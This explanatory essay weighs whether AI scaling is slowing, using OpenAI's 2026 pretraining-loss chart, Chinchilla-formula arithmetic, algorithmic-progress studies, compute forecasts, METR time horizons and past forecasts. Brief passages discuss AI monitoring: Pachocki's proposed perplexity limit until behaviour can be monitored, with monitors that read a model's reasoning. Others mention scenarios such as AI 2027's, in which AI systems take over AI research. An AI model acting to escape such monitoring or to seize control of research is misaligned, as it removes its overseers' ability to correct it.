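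AI Futures Project expected OpenAI to build GPT-5 by adding post-training to GPT-4.5 or to another base model of similar size. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could get more from post-training a smaller model at the time.

Sutskever has since called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He says "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Sara Hooker, a former Google Brain researcher who now runs the start-up Adaption Labs, said "scaling laws are broken now" in a February 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’*.

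### A bent curve or a high price

People who say that scaling has slowed may mean that a large training run ends with a higher loss than its developer extrapolated from smaller runs. They may also mean that loss still falls as predicted, but the next increase in scale costs more than it is worth. Task scores can't distinguish between these two claims, and the 2024 reports were mostly about how well the new models performed tasks.

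Even if the power law continues to hold, each further improvement costs more. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute, divided well between parameters and text, removes about a third of the reducible loss. Suppose a $100 million run ends with the same reducible loss as Chinchilla, 0.156 nats. A $1 billion run would reduce that to 0.104 nats, and a $10 billion run to 0.069. The increase from $1 billion to $10 billion would cost ten times as much as the first increase but lower the loss by only two thirds as much, so each unit of improvement would cost 15 times as much.

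Much of Hooker's case is about cost. She allowed that pretraining might still bring some gains, but doubted that anyone would make their model four times larger in the next year. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, that would take 16 times the training compute, and each token would cost about four times as much to serve. A developer could reasonably refuse to pay for that even if performance were still improving with scale exactly as the scaling laws predict.

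She has also argued that small models keep overtaking older large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, did better on many tests than Falcon 180B, an open model from the year before with over 20 times the parameters. This is good evidence against judging a model by its size. But Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and the corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.93 nats, compared with 2.02 for Llama 3 8B. With the same text and methods, Falcon should have done better. Llama's better results suggest that changes in text or methods lowered the loss curve, not that the old curve had flattened.

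Others disagree with Hooker. In Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), an executive told the audience that "the scaling laws are holding," though Microsoft sells computing power and has an interest in that being true. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. But the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their losses, so there was also little hard evidence that it was still working for them.

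### Four years of losses from OpenAI

That changed on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. It had measured all of them on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives a few of the values in his text. Microsoft, which had access to the test data, then added one for its own model, MAI-2 Base. The last column below is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right tokens:

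| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Mean probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki says the model at 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results on the open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for over a year.

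The loss fell unevenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR describe a fit with two straight lines. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Even the slow line overstates the progress in the middle years, because the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08, roughly as much as the line gives for its whole period. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that GPT-5.2 hardly differs from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

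People who said in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had stalled were therefore describing something real, at least at OpenAI. The exception is GPT-4.5, which has a similar loss to GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So OpenAI's large run lowered the loss, and the company took about a year to match it with a regular product. GPT-4.5 looked like a failure of scaling because its benchmark results were weak, but reasoning models were gaining much more from post-training at the time.

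Developers may also have made progress during the flat years that a chart of loss by date doesn't show. Instead of lowering the loss, they can use better methods and longer training to reach the same loss with a smaller model, which takes less compute for each answer.

OpenAI credits the fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that helped with the work. It does not say how much came from compute alone. Raschka, who had been saying for a year that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring", takes the chart as confirmation. The chart refutes the strong claim that pretraining could bring no further gains, but it is less clear whether the gains came from larger runs.

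### What could distort the chart?

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. The new vocabulary is about twice as large, so its tokens tend to be longer, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 on tokens that averaged 4 bytes, or 0.228 nats per byte. A later model with the same loss on tokens that averaged 4.4 bytes would have 0.207 nats per byte, a 9 percent improvement, but the chart would show no change. Without a correction, the chart would therefore understate improvement during the flat years. A tokenizer change would explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed the vocabulary again and made the tokens shorter.

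Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. A small test set makes each loss less certain. But all the models are tested on the same code, so an unusually hard file raises all their losses, and comparing the models cancels much of the noise. A loss that keeps falling over several models is unlikely to be due to chance.

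The choice of code seems a more serious problem. If the test files are recent, they use libraries and conventions that GPT-3.5 could not have seen, which gives later models an advantage unrelated to general ability. A developer can also lower this loss by training on more code. Raschka cites adjusting the share of code in the training mix as an example of the dull work that still brings gains. OpenAI left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data made loss on code a poor measure of their abilities. The same problem affects, to a lesser degree, any comparison between models trained on different amounts of code.

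The date of the acceleration is also less certain than its existence. The steep line covers only nine months, and the horizontal axis shows release dates, which can be long after training ended. If OpenAI started releasing models sooner after training, the loss would seem to fall faster than the research was progressing.

### Why the chart does not test a scaling law

Researchers test a scaling law by varying the parameters, tokens or compute while keeping the text, vocabulary and training method the same. OpenAI's models probably differ in all of these, and the chart plots their losses only against dates. Raschka would like the losses plotted against training compute. That would help, but a model trained with more compute in 2026 also had better text and methods than one from 2023, so the slope would still combine the effects of scale and other changes.

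The unknown floor adds to the difficulty. The loss fell by 0.15 nats between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, and the floor determines how large an achievement that was. Here is how much compute the fall would have taken with three made-up floors, if the corrected Chinchilla exponents applied to OpenAI's code and methods had not changed:

| Floor, in nats per token | Reducible loss removed | Compute needed |
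|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 4 times as much |
| 0.4 | 29% | 7 times |
| 0.6 | 48% | 41 times |

The published losses are consistent with all three rows. OpenAI could have reached 0.76 with a modest increase in compute, a huge increase, or the same compute and better methods. The company expects that near the loss floor, small improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in ability.

A proper test would compare a model's final loss with a forecast made from much smaller runs that used the same methods, as OpenAI reported doing for GPT-4. If OpenAI has made such forecasts for its later models, publishing them with the results would settle whether its models' loss is still falling with scale as predicted.

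### A limit measured in perplexity

Pachocki published the losses partly to propose that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One condition for crossing it could be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out. The business news site PYMNTS points out that he set neither a first limit nor a date. At the rate of the steep line, a model at 0.76 would have a successor at 0.70 in about five months.

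The main advantage of perplexity as a measure is that it reflects improvements in efficiency. A limit on training compute would barely restrain a developer who learned to reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations. A METR employee, posting in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

But a perplexity limit would leave developers free to keep improving their models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity misses at least half of what matters. He also doubts that lower perplexity necessarily caused the leap in mathematics, since almost everything about the models was improving at once. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say that low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate.

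Comparing developers is another obstacle. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says that the 0.819 for MAI-2 Base is directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, and close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, because both companies use the same tokenizer. He calls Microsoft's access to the test data a special case. For other developers, he suggests bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

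This removes the effect of token length, but each developer would still have to run its model on the same text, and that text could not have been in any of the models' training data. A fixed limit on code would also tempt developers to train on less code and improve their models in other ways.

### How much of the progress is scale?

Researchers often express improvements in training text and methods as a multiple of compute. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, it doubles the developer's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated this gain in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) from over 200 language-model evaluations published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which a parameter or token becomes worth more each year, and found that the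 compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months.

That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year over a similar period. At these rates, compute accounts for about 60 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also concluded that extra compute had contributed more than better methods. At the end of 2025, Ho and others estimated the efficiency gains again in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using models' scores on many tests. Their new estimates were higher but broadly consistent with the old one.

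This division assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took the earlier work to imply that efficiency had grown about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other improvements in the literature added less than another tenfold.

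Much of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose loss falls faster as compute grows, so the reduction in compute from switching depends on scale. Suppose the new design's scaling exponent is 1.2 times the old one's. To match the loss the new design reaches with compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^1.2, so the reduction factor grows as C^0.2. A twofold reduction in a small experiment becomes eightfold with a thousand times the compute and 32-fold with a million times. Including this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold at the largest scale.

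This result is extrapolated from small runs, but it weakens the case for treating scale and methods as separate sources of progress. In this account, the transformer helped so much because developers also scaled it up, and someone who trained only small models would have seen far slower progress. A forecast that adds separate trends for compute and efficiency may be wrong if either slows.

### Better text or better models?

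Patel and Han divided the efficiency gains further, into those from text and those from the model and its training. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text, then compared them by their scores on ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss, because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text.

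With 10^19 FLOP, they found that six years of better text helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement were nearly independent. If their effects multiply, the total is 44 times, so the compute needed halved about every 13 months. That rate is near the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range, as expected for small models if some gains grow with scale.

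Patel and Han argue that model research contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, because it kept training stable and got around limits on memory and communication. A test at a single small scale doesn't measure that contribution, so they warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They also expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models.

Their scale could also bias the result in the other direction. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even the oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens, enough to train that model without repeating data. GPT-3 used over 30,000 times as much compute, and a developer at that scale would have had to repeat OpenWebText more than 30 times. The experiment therefore leaves out the benefit of the newer collections' size for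 large models. The result is also uncertain because a filter can raise test scores without lowering the loss.

If better text has driven most of the gains, progress could slow once developers have collected and cleaned the existing text. But Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that much of the work on training text consists of trying a change and measuring the result, which AI systems could learn to do.

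Evidence is mixed on how much AI systems already speed up this research. METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that its models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. OpenAI attributes only a minor part of the fall in its own models' pretraining loss to automation. The two accounts need not conflict, because METR measured ability after all stages of training and OpenAI measured pretraining alone. Outsiders cannot check either account very well, because Anthropic redacted some of METR's key findings and OpenAI has not published the compute behind its chart.

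## How far can future capability be forecast from scale?

Forecasting capability from scale takes a series of estimates. Spending and chip prices determine how much compute developers have, and better text and training methods make that compute equivalent to a larger amount, called effective compute. A scaling law then predicts the loss, and forecasters must still estimate what a model with that loss can do. An error in any estimate carries into the later ones. Other forecasters skip the loss and extrapolate from earlier test scores.

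### One year along the chain

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on chips has bought about 1.5 times as much performance every year. Multiplying these two rates gives roughly the same fivefold growth. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves nearly threefold a year, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

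Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, with the best split between parameters and text, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.178. One year therefore multiplies it by

15^(−0.178) = 0.62

which is a cut of 38 percent. For a model at Chinchilla's level, the total loss would drop from 1.97 to 1.91 nats.

Predicting which abilities that 38 percent reduction in loss will bring is much harder. By the same formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss was 14 percent lower than Gopher's. Chinchilla scored 11 points higher than Gopher on RACE-h, a reading test, but exactly the same on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A year of progress equals about three reductions of that size, but the formula can't be used to predict which test scores will change.

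The inputs are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold for the yearly growth in compute, and Ho and colleagues' range for efficiency works out at 1.8- to 5.3-fold. The other rows below are made-up cases:

| Case | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | × 5 | × 3 | × 15 | 38% |
| Low end of both ranges | × 4 | × 1.8 | × 7 | 30% |
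| High end of both ranges | × 6 | × 5.3 | × 32 | 46% |
| Compute grows half as fast | × 2.5 | × 3 | × 7.5 | 30% |
| No extra compute | × 1 | × 3 | × 3 | 18% |
| Sudden advance in methods | × 5 | × 10 | × 50 | 50% |

Because the exponent is small, large differences in effective compute produce modest differences in loss. The choice of curve affects the forecast about as much as these differences in compute. With Ludziejewski and colleagues' exponent for dense models, 0.094, the central case removes only 22 percent of the reducible loss, though that reducible loss is larger because their fitted floor is lower.

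The formula is least useful for the largest models, which are the ones forecasters most want to predict. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For a compute-optimal run of that size, the corrected formula leaves a reducible loss of 0.047 nats, and another year of scaling would remove 0.018 nats of it. But the estimated floor, the loss that scaling can't remove, has a standard error of 0.03 nats, so forecasters can't use the formula to work out how much reducible loss a model of that size has left.

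### Can compute keep growing fivefold a year?

Compute is the easiest part of the forecast to check a year or two ahead, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest one known to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. If training achieves 40 percent of that rate, Colossus 2 could complete a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4.

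Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in the same time. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a training run would require 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP by then. To stay on that trend, a developer would have to train for longer, use lower-precision arithmetic or combine several sites.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If compute for the largest training run grows fivefold a year and supply only 2.5-fold, the run's share of supply doubles every year. Starting from 1 percent, it would reach 32 percent after five years. Leading developers also need many of their chips to serve users and run research experiments.

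So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. To reach 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year. Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more with each watt, and Epoch AI estimates about fourfold growth in computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

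The forecast depends on construction that had barely begun by spring 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project, will probably exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026. OpenAI would therefore need a lot of capacity from elsewhere to reach its 2027 figure.

AI companies could run out of money before they run out of power. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Tripling every year would bring that to $1.35 trillion in 2029. Anthropic's spending started lower and is growing faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Such growth can continue only while revenue, or investors' confidence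 in future revenue, keeps pace.

In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the supply of compute, power and data up to 2030 and judged that each possible bottleneck could probably be overcome. The study assessed whether developers could continue the trend, not whether they will find it worth the price. It also covered only the inputs, so capability could still improve more slowly even if compute grows as expected.

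### Extending an index of test scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability from benchmark scores, without using compute or loss. Epoch AI built it from nearly 40 benchmarks, using a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Researchers can therefore compare models evaluated on different benchmarks, and the index can keep rising after models have mastered the older ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

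The best score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI fits a linear trend of 14 points a year to these reasoning models and 6 points a year to models without reasoning training. The gain from one record to the next is uncertain. Fable 5's 90 percent interval, 159.3 to 165.8, contains the score of the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro.

Such a line, drawn in April 2024, would have underestimated later progress. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace was about 8 points a year until that month and about 15 afterwards. Extending the earlier trend from GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6 would have given a forecast of about 145 for June 2026, more than 17 points too low. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and the smooth trend in training compute gave forecasters no sign of it.

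### Extending the length of tasks

METR's time horizons use a unit that is easier to picture. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model several times on the same tasks and fits a curve, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, s sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. If s is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

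The horizon describes task difficulty rather than the model's working time, since the model usually works several times faster than a person. The 50 percent chance of success is also an average across tasks with very different success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

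In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts. The last column applies each rate to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 70 hours |
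| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1,600 hours |

The forecasts range from less than two working weeks to 40, at 40 hours per week. They also depend on the choice of tasks. On the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, which changed the exact horizons.

Successive tenfold increases in a model's time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

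This probably makes the 89-day doubling time too short. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in February 2025. That is a doubling every 80 days, mostly across the easy part of the scale. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a rate, but the slower figure comes from the part of the scale that matters for forecasts.

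The task set also has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for 5 of those and estimated the rest. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can no longer tell from the data at what task length its success rate would fall to half.

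METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because no program can mark the answers.

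Neither the index nor the horizon includes a term for compute, so anyone who extends their trends assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing at the same rate. If progress on both is proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, and compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year while efficiency gains continued, both trends would slow by about a quarter. The index would rise 10 points a year instead of 14, and the horizon would double every 176 days instead of every 131. This rule is rough, since the index sped up in 2024 without a comparable change in compute growth.

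METR extends an exponential because it fits the data better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. But as with reinforcement learning, early data cannot show where an S-curve would level off, so the good fit so far is weak evidence about when growth will slow.

### What past forecasts got wrong

Forecasters have often underestimated test scores. In 2021, one group predicted MMLU results for June 2023, and Chinchilla passed its figure 15 months early. More recently, *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon of models that answer without writing out any reasoning. It predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough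 because Astra scored close to the most the tests can measure, but even the lower bound of 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

Some also expected AI to speed up AI research less than it seems to have done. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, but after investigating Anthropic it estimated a speed-up of about two times.

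The best-known forecast in the other direction is AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam points to a 2025 chart from AI 2027 on which models would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, or about one working week.

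The scenario's inputs have held up better. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumed that the leading company would use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027 and that its costs would triple each year, both close to OpenAI's plans. Mowshowitz even considers METR's finding about Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. So the scenario was roughly right about compute, much too optimistic about task length and possibly too cautious about the pace of research.

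Naam's larger complaint is that tests exaggerate what models can do at work. Using data that Google and OpenAI published about their own research, and adjusting for unclear instructions and broken tools, he calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths inferred from the capabilities index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

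Part of this gap comes from how each side measures human time. METR's testers are new to each task, and an expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold correction would leave a gap of three or four times. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the top two on its index, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

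Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecast, because the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew so little between June and October. But the company's other figures suggest faster progress. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, the estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. On a curve like METR's, these gains imply that the horizon doubled every three to five months, close to the trend on tests.

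Both readings can be right, because an agent that handles more of the long tasks may still fail one short task in five for reasons unrelated to length, such as an ambiguous request. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models. The rates depend on which tasks researchers hand over, and that selection probably changes as the agents improve.

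### Will progress speed up or slow down?

Progress could speed up if AI systems raise the efficiency term themselves, as METR believes they already have at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Both findings could be true, since a company can spend more on experiments and staff without making its training runs grow faster.

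Forecasters changed their predicted dates even though Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research that year at less than 50%. He also warns that small changes in the assumed rate of acceleration can greatly shift the predicted date.

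Progress could slow if the inputs to training become harder to scale. Ord's argument about reinforcement learning implies that a cheap source of improvement is running out, because another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute now adds heavily to the total cost of training. If growth in total compute also slows towards the growth rate of chip supply, better methods would have to compensate.

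The same lead in compute should also bring a smaller advantage in loss over time. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, using ten times as much compute lowers loss by 0.053 nats relative to a model trained with Chinchilla's compute, but by only 0.016 nats relative to one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Smaller developers would then trail by less in loss, even if the largest ones kept using the same multiple of their compute. Whether they would also catch up in ability depends on how much the last few hundredths of a nat improve it, and OpenAI expects reductions near the loss floor to matter more.

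Pachocki thinks the efficiency term could jump. After OpenAI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics, he finds it conceivable that a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, so new ideas would still have to wait for test runs.

Pachocki expects further new abilities at a loss (log-perplexity) of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't tie that forecast to any task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said in a remark quoted by thezvi that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. He writes of the next ones, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.
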